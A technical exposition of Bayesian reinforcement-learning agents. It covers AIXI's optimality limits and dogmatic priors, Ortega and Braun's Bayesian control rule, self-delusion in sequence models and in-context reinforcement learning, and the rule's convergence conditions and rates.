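According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), Hutter had also conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal. An agent has this property if the gap between its expected future reward and the best it could still get from its current position tends to zero on average over time. Orseau disproved the conjecture in *Optimality issues of universal greedy agents with static priors* (2010), for any Bayes-optimal agent whose class includes all computable environments.

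Leike's version of the proof uses an environment where one action always gives reward 0.5 and the other leads into a corridor without rewards, long enough that rewards beyond it are discounted to almost nothing. If the agent entered the corridor infinitely often, its expected future reward on entering would have to approach zero, because a Bayes-optimal agent learns to predict the rewards of its own policy. But this environment fits everything the agent has seen, so the environment's weight never falls below its prior weight $w$, and always taking the 0.5 action has an expected value of at least $w/2$. This is a contradiction, so the agent must eventually stop entering the corridor. A second environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards gives reward 1 for the action the agent no longer takes. The agent never observes this change and forgoes half of the available reward forever.

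Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". It may not be a defect, since an agent that never stops exploring will eventually try the dangerous options too. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) argues that an asymptotically optimal agent is doomed for this reason, whereas AIXI may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. Lattimore and Hutter also show that no deterministic policy can meet the stronger requirement that the gap itself tends to zero in every computable environment, so the Bayes-optimal policy does no worse than other deterministic policies by that standard.

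Other agents meet weaker versions of the standard. Lattimore's BayesExp alternates between AIXI's behaviour and phases of pure exploration, and is weakly asymptotically optimal if its horizon grows slowly enough. With posterior sampling, the expected gap between the agent's value and the optimal value tends to zero. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an agent that doesn't model its environment, and proves that it eventually comes within any chosen margin of optimal, provided its class of hypotheses includes the truth.

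### Dogmatic priors

Whether the agent is sensible to stop exploring depends on its prior. In the lever example, suppose that pulling the right lever in the second environment stops both levers from ever paying again. Trying the right lever is then worth $0.1T$ and pulling only the left lever is worth $0.5T$, so the agent never tries the right one, however large $T$ is. Nothing it sees while pulling the left lever can change this choice, because that lever pays the same in both environments.

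Leike and Hutter generalize this to any computable policy $\pi$, however bad. For a small number $\varepsilon$, they add an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, and gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. This environment gets weight $1/2$, and all the original weights are multiplied by $\varepsilon/2$. While the agent follows $\pi$, its observations can't distinguish the added environment from $\xi$, so its belief in the added environment stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. It therefore expects an average reward of at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ from deviating, and follows $\pi$ for as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an agent that expects 0.02 per step from $\pi$ will never try an action that gives reward 1 in the true environment.

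The punishing environment already belongs to AIXI's class, so this construction changes only the weights. With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI would predict only a third of the bits correctly, while tossing a coin would get half right. It could also get stuck on any slot machine that pays something. An agent that cares only about the next reward would avoid this failure in the prediction task, because the threat of future punishment doesn't affect it.

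The same change of prior hardly matters in pure prediction. Every environment keeps at least $\varepsilon/2$ of its original weight, so the mixture's total logarithmic loss rises by at most $\ln(2/\varepsilon)$, which is 5.3 nats for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Unlike a predictor, which gets evidence against its mistakes whatever it believes, an agent gets only the evidence that its own actions produce.

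Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such a prior is unnatural. But AIXI's weights depend on which universal computer is used to measure program length, and they knew of no principled way to single out a natural one. The objection is weaker for a designer with 16 hand-written environments, who can check whether any of them contains an irreversible punishment and how much weight it has.

These criticisms don't affect the result for ergodic processes. An environment that punishes the agent forever is not ergodic, so it isn't in the class. With a growing horizon, the theorem holds for any positive prior weights, so the prior affects how fast the agent learns but not whether it does. AIXI also still learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes. However, the claim in Hutter's overview, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, that AIXI is "universally optimal" looks untenable. Leike concludes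 that none of AIXI's remaining optimality properties is both non-trivial and independent of the prior, and that AIXI is therefore a relative theory of intelligence.

### The cost of planning

All of this assumes that the agent can compute $\pi^\xi$. The direct method is to apply the calculation for a known environment to the mixture. With two actions and two possible observations, there are about a million histories for 10 steps and about a trillion for 20.

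AIXI is incomputable. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that there isn't even a procedure whose successive guesses always settle on AIXI's action. Such a procedure does exist for a version that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected reward, but there is no limit on how long its guesses take to settle.

Finite classes avoid this problem, but planning in them is still hard. A computer can find the optimal policy for a single known Markov decision process in time polynomial in the number of states. But a mixture of such processes is generally not a Markov decision process, because the right action depends on what the agent has learned about which process it is in. The identity of the true environment acts as a hidden state that no action can change. Leike cites a proof that planning with this kind of hidden state is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard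 as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. No known method solves such problems in polynomial time.

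## The Bayesian control rule: a mixture of experts that acts

The Bayesian control rule avoids planning in the mixture by reusing policies that the designer already has. In Ortega and Braun's notation, adapted here, expert $i$ has a policy $\pi_i(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ and a prediction $\rho_i(o_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ of what the environment will return, where $o_t$ now includes the reward. The prediction is exactly right if environment $i$ is the true one. The goal is to stay close to the expert that fits the true environment, not to maximise the average reward across the candidate environments.

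### Measuring closeness to an expert

Ortega and Braun measure closeness by relative entropy. If the expert gives the possible outcomes $x$ the probabilities $p(x)$ and the agent gives them $q(x)$, the relative entropy is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The relative entropy is zero if the expert's and the agent's probabilities agree and positive otherwise. Suppose an expert pulls the left of two levers with probability 0.9, while the agent pulls each lever with probability 0.5. The relative entropy is then $0.9\log_2 1.8 + 0.1\log_2 0.2$, or 0.53 bits. It would be infinite if the agent never pulled the left lever. In data compression, it is the average number of extra bits per pull needed to record the expert's pulls with a code designed for the agent's probabilities.

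The agent can differ from the expert in its actions and in its predictions. The goal is to minimise the total of both differences over time, averaged over the candidates:

$$\sum_i w_i \sum_t \mathbb{E}_i\Big[D\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid h_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid h_{<t})\big) + D\big(\rho_i(\cdot \mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot \mid h_{<t}a_t)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ and $\rho$ are the agent's own policy and predictions, and $\mathbb{E}_i$ averages over the histories that can arise if expert $i$ is the one that fits.

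Suppose first that the agent only watches while the fitting expert acts. The solution is then the ordinary Bayes mixture, which averages the experts' policies and predictions with the weights

$$b_i(h_{<t}) \;\propto\; w_i \prod_{\tau<t} \pi_i(a_\tau \mid h_{<\tau})\,\rho_i(o_\tau \mid h_{<\tau}a_\tau).$$

An expert's weight is its prior weight times the probability it assigned to everything that happened, including the actions. The actions are good evidence because they come from an expert designed for the true environment. With 16 equally weighted experts, the earlier bound of 2.8 nats (4 bits) therefore applies to the total relative entropy.

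### What goes wrong when the agent acts

Letting this mixture choose the actions creates a problem for the weight update. The agent would draw an expert according to the weights $b_i$, take that expert's action, observe the result and update the weights as before. This update treats each action as the choice of an expert who knows the environment, although the action came from the agent's own random draw.

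An agent chooses between two levers. In one environment, the left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and the right lever with probability 0.2. In the other, the probabilities are swapped. Each environment has an expert who pulls the better lever 90% of the time, and both experts start with weight 1/2. The table shows the weight on the "left is better" expert for a case where the agent pulls the left lever.

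| After one left pull | Counting the pull as evidence | Counting only the result |
|---|---|---|
| Result not yet known | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| No reward | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Reward | 0.97 | 0.80 |

In the middle row, the naive weight is $\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 0.69$. The failure has raised the agent's confidence in the left lever when it should have lowered it. The agent will pull left again with probability 0.65 instead of the correct 0.26.

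The error also reinforces itself. Each left pull multiplies the naive odds in favour of "left is better" by 9, and a missing reward divides them by only 4. After ten left pulls without a reward, the naive odds are about 3,300 to 1 in favour of the left lever, while the correct odds are about a million to 1 against it.

Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, demonstrated this in a small simulation with two experts. One expert chose between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and predicted a binary observation with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The other expert reversed both pairs. An agent that had adopted the right expert deviated from it by 0 bits, and one that had adopted the wrong expert deviated by 2.65 bits. In 1,000 runs of the naive mixture, some settled at 0 and others at 2.65. An agent that did not treat its own actions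 as evidence always reached 0, though more slowly. These results are expected because an action shifts the naive odds by a factor of 9, while an observation shifts them by a factor of only 1.5.

The 4-bit guarantee does not prevent this failure, because it averages over histories in which the fitting expert chose the actions, and an agent that chooses its own actions produces different histories.

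### Actions as interventions

The correction comes from the theory of causality developed by Judea Pearl and others. An intervention sets a variable's value from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. In the calculation, one replaces the variable's usual probability with 1 for the chosen value and leaves all the other probabilities unchanged.

Ortega and Braun illustrate the idea with a statistician who fits a model to data and then uses it to simulate another data point. She would not count the simulated point as evidence, since it only reflects what the model already contained. But if she feeds it into the real source and the source responds, the response is evidence, and its probability may depend on the point she fed in. Likewise, an agent learns nothing from having pulled the left lever, but it does learn from the resulting reward.

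Replacing the probability of each past action by 1 gives the corrected weights:

$$v_i(h_{<t}) = \frac{w_i \prod_{\tau<t} \rho_i(o_\tau \mid h_{<\tau}a_\tau)}{\sum_j w_j \prod_{\tau<t} \rho_j(o_\tau \mid h_{<\tau}a_\tau)}.$$

The actions still appear in the formula, but only as conditions for predicting the observations.

The Bayes-optimal policy of the previous section uses these same beliefs. Nearly all methods of adaptive control work without considering causality. Ortega and Braun raise this as an objection and answer that those methods fix a policy before the interaction starts, in which case the two ways of updating agree. The difference matters only when the agent is uncertain about which policy to follow and resolves that uncertainty during the interaction, as a mixture of experts does.

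The effect of an intervention also depends on what causes what. The corrected weights assume that the environment was there before the agent acted. If someone instead hid a prize in whichever box the agent had just chosen, the choice would determine where the prize was.

### The rule and why it is optimal

The agent first gives each expert its prior weight, $v_i = w_i$. At every step, it then does the following:

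1. Draw an expert at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights.
2. Draw an action from that expert's policy, given the actual history, and take it.
3. Observe the result, including the reward.
4. Multiply each expert's weight by the probability it gave to that result, then rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.

The first two steps together give each action the probability $\sum_i v_i(h_{<t})\,\pi_i(a_t \mid h_{<t})$. With 16 experts, each time step requires sampling one expert and one action and doing 16 multiplications, plus whatever the experts compute. The agent draws a new expert at every time step, though variants that keep the same expert for longer are often better.

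Ortega and Braun's Theorem 1 states that this is the unique solution to the minimisation problem when the average over histories treats past actions as interventions. The proof considers one step at a time. For the actions at step $t$, the quantity to minimise is

$$\sum_i w_i \sum_{h} P_i(\hat h) \sum_a \pi_i(a \mid h)\,\log\frac{\pi_i(a \mid h)}{\pi(a \mid h)},$$

where $P_i(\hat h)$ is the probability of the history with its actions set from outside, so it's just the product of expert $i$'s probabilities for the observations. The logarithm splits into two terms, and only the one with $\pi$ in it depends on the agent. By Bayes' rule, $w_i P_i(\hat h) = P(\hat h)\,v_i(h)$, where $P(\hat h)$ is the weighted average of the $P_i(\hat h)$. What remains is a constant minus

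$$\sum_h P(\hat h)\sum_a \Big[\sum_i v_i(h)\,\pi_i(a \mid h)\Big]\log \pi(a \mid h).$$

For each history, the sum over actions is largest when $\pi(a \mid h)$ equals the expression in square brackets, which is the control rule. The factor $P(\hat h)$ weights each history but doesn't change which policy is best for it. The same argument applies to the predictions.

The 4-bit limit doesn't carry over to the theorem. Suppose two experts make identical predictions, but each prefers a different lever and pulls it 90% of the time. No observation can then change their weights, so the agent loses 0.53 bits at every step. Whether the agent ends up acting like the right expert depends on further conditions on the experts and the environment.

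The goal is also not defined in terms of reward. In the two-lever example, an agent that has identified the right expert copies it, including the 10% of pulls on the worse lever. It earns 0.74 per step, or 7,400 over 10,000 steps, while always pulling the better lever would earn 8,000. The agent therefore succeeds on the standalone yardstick but falls 600 short of the informed optimum. The designer can remove the shortfall by making each expert optimal for its own environment, but Ortega and Braun acknowledge that computing an optimal policy can be intractable.

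Ortega and Braun's main experiment uses optimal experts. There are ten levers with unknown payout probabilities, and one expert for every possible combination of probabilities, which always pulls the best lever for that combination. The weights form a continuous distribution, but the algorithm is simple. The agent counts each lever's successes and failures, draws a payout probability for each lever from the resulting belief, and pulls the lever with the highest draw. This is posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. Ortega and Braun derive it from the relative-entropy goal.

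Over 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps each, the control rule eventually performed about as well as Gittins indices, an exact method for bandits with discounted rewards. Gittins indices did clearly better early on, but they took several hours to compute before play could start. A simpler strategy, which usually pulled the lever with the best average reward so far and occasionally a random one, pulled the best lever only about 60% of the time even late in each run.

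Ortega and Braun also tested the rule in a 7-by-7 maze whose one-way passages can lead a learner into loops that give some reward, but less than the best route. The control rule reached an average reward of 0.36 per step, compared with 0.31 for the best of three settings of R-learning, an established method. Two of those settings learned faster at first, and the control rule overtook them only after about 125,000 steps.

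All the exploration in these experiments comes from random draws. Unlike the Bayes-optimal policy, the control rule does not plan, so it never chooses an action for the information it might yield, and it never runs a test that none of its experts would run. In some environments, this makes the agent far slower to find the right expert.

### The same error in sequence models

Even a careful designer can build the naive mixture by accident, without writing down any experts or weights. Suppose a company records many experts at work on many tasks, trains a sequence model to predict the next item in the recordings, and then carries out the actions the model predicts. The recordings don't include what each expert knew about its task. A well-trained model infers this from the expert's past actions, and it will make the same inference from actions it generated itself.

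*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls the result self-delusion. In its smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is, so every recording shows the expert opening a box and finding the prize. A model trained on these recordings doesn't know which box to open, so it picks one at random. It then predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, because the opened box always did in the recordings, but the correct probability is 1/2.

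They also simulated a bandit with five levers. The best lever pays with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25, and the expert pulls the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Of three 20-step runs that counted past actions as evidence, two settled on a wrong lever. In one of these, the agent pulled lever 3 in 19 of the 20 steps and received five rewards. Lever 3 was then about 20,000 times less likely than lever 1 to be the best based on the rewards alone, but about 31 billion times more likely when the pulls also counted as evidence. In three runs that treated actions as interventions, the agent tried more levers and settled on the best one each time. Six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic is the same as in the two-lever example.

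A related problem arises when a user asks a model to predict the next actions in a recording that ends well. Ortega and colleagues point out that the user's choice of a goal is an action and provides no evidence about the task. A model that treats the goal as an observation will infer that it is in an environment where success is likely.

Self-delusion does little harm when the observations already reveal the task. A robot that can see a labelled map of the maze doesn't need to infer the layout from its own movements. Self-delusion is most dangerous when the observations are ambiguous and the recorded experts knew something that is missing from the model's observations.

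The same difficulty appears in other forms in imitation learning. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) connects it to the "latching" problem in automated driving. When a human driver brakes for a hazard, the brake indicator on the dashboard lights up. A model trained on recordings may learn to brake when the indicator is on, because the two occur together in the data. Once it brakes, the indicator lights up and it keeps braking. Models of the environment have a similar weakness. *Do-JEPA* (2026) explains that training on logged data teaches a model to predict what happened next, while planning requires predicting what would happen if the agent acted differently. A low prediction error on the logs doesn't show that a model can do this.

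### Training on the right expert's action

More recordings of the same kind would not prevent self-delusion. If the model takes an action that the recorded expert did not, the recording can't show what would have followed. Switching to another recording that starts with the model's action doesn't help, because it may come from a different task. Ortega and colleagues regarded learning from such recordings alone as an open problem. Later work has added assumptions about the hidden information. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), for example, separates hidden factors that the expert can see from those it can't, and reduces imitation to solving equations for averages conditional on what is observable.

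The problem is easier if an expert who knows the task is available during training. In Ortega and colleagues' counterfactual teaching, the model acts, and at each step the expert says what it would have done in the same position. Training raises the probability the model assigns to the expert's answer, but only the model's own action enters the history.

This works because the model chose the actions in the history without being given the task. Among training histories that are identical so far, only the observations therefore carry information about the task. The best prediction of the expert's answer then equals the control rule's action probability, $\sum_i v_i \pi_i$, so the model follows the control rule without computing the weights $v_i$.

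The procedure resembles DAgger, an earlier method in which an expert labels the situations that a student reaches. DAgger corrects for the student drifting into situations the expert never visited, and it becomes less necessary as the student's predictions improve. But a larger model or more data does not remove self-delusion, so the expert's corrections are essential here.

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same principle with a simpler procedure. Their decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) is a neural network of the type used in language models. For each training example, a task is drawn at random, and a policy, which can be purely random, interacts with it to produce a record of actions and results. The network learns to predict the task's optimal action from this record. The designer can compute that action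 because the task is known during training. In a new task, the network starts with an empty record, then repeatedly draws an action from its prediction and adds the action and its result to the record. Its parameters stay fixed throughout.

The two-lever example shows why it matters which policy produced the records. Among records that consist of one unrewarded left pull, "left" is the correct label in 20% if a random policy produced them and in 69% if the 90% experts did. A perfectly trained network would reproduce the correct weight in the first case and the deluded weight in the second.

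Lee and colleagues call a source of records compliant if each action depends only on the record so far, not on hidden knowledge of the task. They prove that a network that exactly fits a training distribution of compliant records chooses actions with the same probabilities as posterior sampling. For tasks with several steps per episode, the proof requires a slightly different training procedure. Compliant sources that cover the same possible records all lead to the same network, so in principle a random policy can supply the training records as well as a sophisticated one.

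The experiments broadly agree with the theory. On 200 new five-lever bandits, DPT had about the same regret over 500 steps as Thompson sampling and a standard optimistic method, although nobody had trained it to explore. In another test, rewards depended on a few hidden features shared by all the levers. The training records came from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored those features, yet DPT learned to use them and clearly outperformed it. In a 10-by-10 dark room with a hidden goal, DPT was given a record of random movements that had earned an average reward of 1.1, and it went on to earn 61.5.

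Lee and colleagues trained a second network on records that included varying amounts of expert behaviour, which breaks the compliance condition. On new records that also contained expert actions, it did better than the first network. It counted the actions as evidence, which was correct because experts had chosen them. The correct treatment of an action therefore depends on who took it, and an agent that learns from others as well as from itself needs to keep track of this. Ortega and colleagues note that this makes training harder. Three past items with two possible values each make eight histories, but 64 if the model must also distinguish items it generated from items it did not.

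The method is limited by its need for optimal labels, because producing them requires solving every training task first. Lee and colleagues found that labels from an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning worked nearly as well in the dark room. The method therefore suits a designer who has simulators for the candidate environments, but is of little use to someone who has only recordings.

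### Do trained networks follow the rule?

The equivalence with posterior sampling assumes that training succeeds perfectly. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) weakens this assumption. It proves that transformers can represent Thompson sampling and several other algorithms, and that training finds them if there is enough data and it is not too different from what the target algorithm would produce. Papers still often describe DPT as a posterior sampler. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), for instance, presents DPT as implicitly forming a belief about the task, sampling a task from that belief and following that task's optimal policy.

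Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether networks trained in practice behave as posterior samplers. They used two properties that every posterior sampler must have in simple bandit problems. First, its action probabilities should depend only on the number of pulls and total reward of each lever, so reordering the record should not change them. Second, an agent shouldn't be able to predict which way its own beliefs will change. If the network uses its own predictions to simulate many continuations of a record, its action probabilities after those continuations should average to its current ones.

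To test the first property, Chen and colleagues compared each network's action probabilities before and after such changes to the record, using 5,000 environments per test. One change sorted the record by reward, and another replaced each lever's rewards with their average plus random noise. DPT failed all 56 tests, across three kinds of bandit and records of 25 to 500 steps. The second property requires a network that also predicts rewards, so they built two variants of DPT that do. One failed all 80 tests and the other failed 78. Redesigning the network to ignore the order of the record made it pass the sorting test but fixed none of its other failures.

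These failures are highly statistically significant, with p-values for DPT of at most 0.0002, but they may still be small, because a test with 5,000 environments can detect very small discrepancies. In bandits with normally distributed rewards, one variant had almost the same regret as Thompson sampling even though it failed the tests. A designer can therefore reasonably expect such a network to perform well on tasks like those it was trained on, but can't rely on a regret bound proved for exact posterior sampling.

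The tests also don't detect self-delusion. The naive mixture in the two-lever example would pass both, because its weights also depend only on the counts and are unpredictable given its own beliefs. A test for self-delusion would have to compare a network's response to an action it took itself with its response to the same action taken by an expert.

The nearest evidence for language models comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned common words numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But Qwen3-32B, the best of those that answered directly, still made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of the runs.

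To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when all the earlier answers were correct, so the length of the text caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. An answer counted as accurate if the latest addition was right given the previous total, so old mistakes carried forward don't explain the decline. Larger models were no less affected. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were not affected by earlier errors, and *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes the finding in the same terms.

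Sinha and colleagues suggest that models trained to predict likely text continue an error-filled history with more errors. This fits the account of self-delusion. Training text comes from careful and careless writers, so a mistake is evidence that the writer is careless. A mistake the model made itself should not affect which kind of writer it imitates. But the experiment doesn't establish this explanation. A direct test would present the same errors once as the model's own answers and once as someone else's.

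## When the Bayesian control rule finds the right expert, and how long it takes

In the two-lever example, the Bayesian control rule soon finds the right expert because every pull gives evidence about the environment, whichever expert recommended it. In other environments, the evidence depends on which experts the agent draws, and the rule may never settle on the right one. Ortega and Braun prove that the rule does settle on the right expert if the class of experts is finite and two assumptions hold, boundedness and consistency.

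### Evidence against a rival

Each expert's predictions amount to a hypothesis about the environment. Let $\rho_*$ be the predictions of the expert that fits, and $\rho_j$ those of a rival. The proof follows the log-likelihood ratio

$$d_t(j) = \sum_{\tau \le t} \ln \frac{\rho_*(o_\tau \mid h_{<\tau}a_\tau)}{\rho_j(o_\tau \mid h_{<\tau}a_\tau)},$$

which rises when the true hypothesis gave the latest observation a higher probability than the rival did, and falls otherwise. The rival's weight is at most $(w_j/w_*)\,e^{-d_t(j)}$, so it vanishes if the ratio grows without limit. With two levers that pay with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the ratio rises by 0.83 nats per pull on average. The odds against the wrong expert typically pass 1,000 to 1 after eight or nine pulls.

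The ratio can grow at different speeds under different experts. If two hypotheses agree about one part of the environment and differ about another, an expert who stays in the first part produces no evidence for one over the other. Ortega and Braun therefore split the sum by which expert was in control at each step. Whichever expert acts, the true hypothesis predicts at least as well on average as any other, so each expert's share of the sum has a mean of at least zero, and time under the wrong expert can't favour the wrong hypothesis on average.

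### Boundedness

The proof also needs individual runs to behave like the average. Boundedness requires that, for any $\delta > 0$, there is a constant $C$ such that each expert's share stays within $C$ of its mean with probability at least $1-\delta$. The same $C$ must work at all times and for every choice of the steps at which that expert is in control. In *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, Ortega and Braun (2013) explain this condition roughly as ensuring that the agent can recover from any initial mistakes.

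Suppose that, in either environment, the two-lever machine has a probability of 1/2 of breaking down for good on the first step, with a warning light to show it. After 100 pulls, the ratio is around 83 if the machine works and zero if it doesn't. The mean is about 42, and both kinds of run drift further and further from it. If the machine is broken, the weights stay at 1/2 and the agent keeps switching between the two experts forever. (It loses no reward by doing so, since neither lever pays any more.)

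Taken literally, the definition excludes even a machine that always works. Each pull moves the ratio up or down by 1.39, so chance deviations from the mean grow in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$. They are typically about 11 after 100 pulls and 111 after 10,000, so no fixed $C$ can cover them. The rule still succeeds because the mean has reached about 8,300 after 10,000 pulls. Boundedness is therefore not necessary for convergence, although the summary of Ortega and Braun's main proof describes it as necessary. *Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule* (Ortega and Braun, 2010) more accurately describes both assumptions as sufficient. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) calls them "arguably quite strong".

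Theorem 2 uses boundedness to show that the true hypothesis keeps some minimum weight. With $N$ experts, each share of the sum is at least $-C$, so the ratio is at least $-NC$ and no rival's weight can greatly exceed that of the true hypothesis. This conclusion doesn't depend on boundedness. Leike and colleagues cite a result that the true environment's weight does not tend to zero under any policy, even in an infinite class.

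In the true environment, the expected value of $e^{-d_t(j)}$ never exceeds 1, whatever the agent does. So with 16 experts that start with equal weights, there is at least a 99% chance that the right expert's weight never falls below 1/1,600. In that case, the agent always has at least a 1/1,600 chance of drawing the right expert.

### The core and consistency

A rival belongs to the core of the right expert if its hypothesis remains indistinguishable from the truth while that expert is in control. More exactly, a rival is outside the core if, for every fixed probability $\xi > 0$, the mean of the right expert's share of the sum eventually exceeds any limit when that expert is in control at each step with probability at least $\xi$.

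By Theorem 3, if boundedness holds, every rival outside the core loses all its weight with probability 1. The right expert keeps some minimum chance of being in control, so its part of the sum grows without limit. The other parts can't cancel this growth because none of them falls far below zero.

Rivals inside the core may keep their weight forever. Consistency requires their policies to converge to the right expert's policy, so that it doesn't matter which of them the agent draws. Suppose there are three levers. In both environments the first pays with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.5, and the environments differ only in the third, which pays very little in either. One expert always pulls the first lever and the other always pulls the second. The agent never pulls the third lever, so its weights never change. If the weights are equal, it earns 0.55 per step on average,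 and if the first expert is the right one, the agent earns about 500 units less than that expert would over 10,000 steps.

The designer can fix this by having both experts pull the first lever. Ortega and Braun compare consistency to the sure-thing principle of decision theory, under which someone who would make the same choice in either of two cases should make it even without knowing which case holds. Here, if two hypotheses predict the same outcomes under the preferred behaviour, there is no reason for their experts to behave differently.

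Under both assumptions, Theorem 4 concludes that the agent's action probabilities converge to those of the right expert with probability 1.

### Ten identical actions in a row

None of these theorems gives a convergence rate, but an example from Ortega and Braun shows how long convergence can take. In one environment, the agent gets a reward of 1 only after choosing action A $k$ times in a row, and choosing B even once resets its progress. In the other environment, A and B are swapped. The agent sees its rewards but not its progress, since otherwise a single action would reveal the environment. The two experts are "always A" and "always B", with equal prior weights.

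Let $k = 10$. A Bayes-optimal agent can play A ten times. If no reward comes, it must be in the other environment, so it plays B ten times. It therefore identifies the environment in 10 steps and gets its first reward after 10 or 20.

The control rule draws a new expert at every step, so it chooses A or B with equal probability. It learns nothing until it has made the same choice ten times in a row, which takes $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ steps on average. (Waiting for ten A's would take 2,046, but ten unrewarded B's are just as informative.) If the reward continues for as long as the agent repeats the right action, the agent loses about 1,000 of the 10,000 units in the running example to this delay. With $k = 20$, the average wait is over a million steps, and an agent with 10,000 steps has about a 1% chance of identifying the environment.

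A small relative entropy does not prevent this delay. Veness, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, bound the rule's regret in bits by

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{w_*} + \sum_{\tau \le t} \log_2 \frac{1}{v_*(h_{<\tau})},$$

where $v_*$ is the current weight of the true hypothesis. If the right expert produces the history, this comes to 1 bit for the prior and 1 bit for each of the first ten actions, or 11 bits in total, however long the run. But the agent has to produce its own history, and a difference of ten bits in the actions means that it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of reproducing the expert's first ten actions. Veness and colleagues warn that mixing experts in this way may not let the posterior concentrate in problems with longer horizons, even if the environments are distinguishable in principle.

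In a harder version, the required run grows over time, with $k = 10\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$. A Bayes-optimal agent that keeps repeating one action still identifies the environment after 100 steps, when $k = 100$. The control rule could produce such a run only by luck. By step 10,000 it needs 1,000 identical actions in a row, while the longest run in 10,000 coin flips is typically about 13. Ortega and Braun say that the rule does not converge in most realisations. In fact, the chance that it ever completes a long enough run is below one in $10^{28}$.

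They attribute this failure to a violation of boundedness, but by their own definitions consistency fails too. When the right expert is in control at a random half of the steps, the decisive run almost certainly never occurs, so the wrong hypothesis is in the core even though its expert's policy differs from the right expert's. But when $k$ is fixed, every possible run eventually occurs and the theorem's conclusion holds, however long that takes. Keeping each expert in control for several steps would help in that case, though Ortega and Braun note that this can also fail when the environment changes over time.

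### Rates under stronger assumptions

Gimelfarb and Kim (2023), in *Thompson Sampling for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes with Uninformative Actions*, prove a rate for an agent that draws a new hypothesis at every step from a finite set. They allow for actions that reveal nothing. For instance, a shopkeeper who lets the stock run low may never see how much customers would have bought. But they assume that in at least one state every expert's action helps tell all the hypotheses apart, and that the agent keeps returning to that state whichever experts it draws. In the shop, this state is the empty shelf, because every expert restocks it and the next day's demand is then visible.

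Under these assumptions, the expected weight on wrong hypotheses is at most $a\,e^{-bt}$ for some positive constants $a$ and $b$, and average regret falls as $1/T$. Total regret therefore stays below a fixed limit, however long the run. This is consistent with the earlier lower bounds proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, because their proofs use options that are harder to tell apart for larger $T$, while the hypotheses here are the same for every $T$.

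Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal (2024), in *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes*, prove a similar result for discounted rewards and possibly continuous states and actions, again with a finite set of hypotheses. The expected loss of reward from the current step onwards shrinks exponentially. Their assumptions make the whole state space accessible and exclude regions that the agent could enter but never leave.

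An exponential rate can still be slow if $b$ is tiny. In the ten-in-a-row example, the expected weight on the wrong hypothesis falls only as about $\tfrac12 e^{-t/1023}$. To know how long the agent will take, a designer needs an estimate of $b$, which depends on how often the experts' combined behaviour produces informative observations.

### Experiments

Ortega and Braun's convergence theorem doesn't cover their ten-lever bandits or their maze, because both use a continuum of experts. In the bandits, the control rule did worse than Gittins indices only early on. Ortega and Braun argue that planned exploration improves only this initial phase, since both methods ultimately need the same amount of information. That is reasonable for bandits, where a single pull is informative, but in the ten-in-a-row example the initial phase takes 1,023 steps instead of 10.

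The maze is a harder test. Reaching the goal earns 2.5, passing through a one-way passage earns 1, and one move in ten does not go as intended. The control rule ended with 0.36 per step, against 0.31 for the best R-learning setting. These are averages over ten runs with standard deviations below 0.01, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The other two R-learning settings reached only 0.231 and 0.205, which suggests that the result depends a lot on how R-learning is tuned. The control rule needed 125,000 steps to take the lead, or roughly 640 for each combination of square and direction. Ortega and Braun attribute the slow start to the initially flat distribution over experts, which makes the agent's early behaviour almost random.

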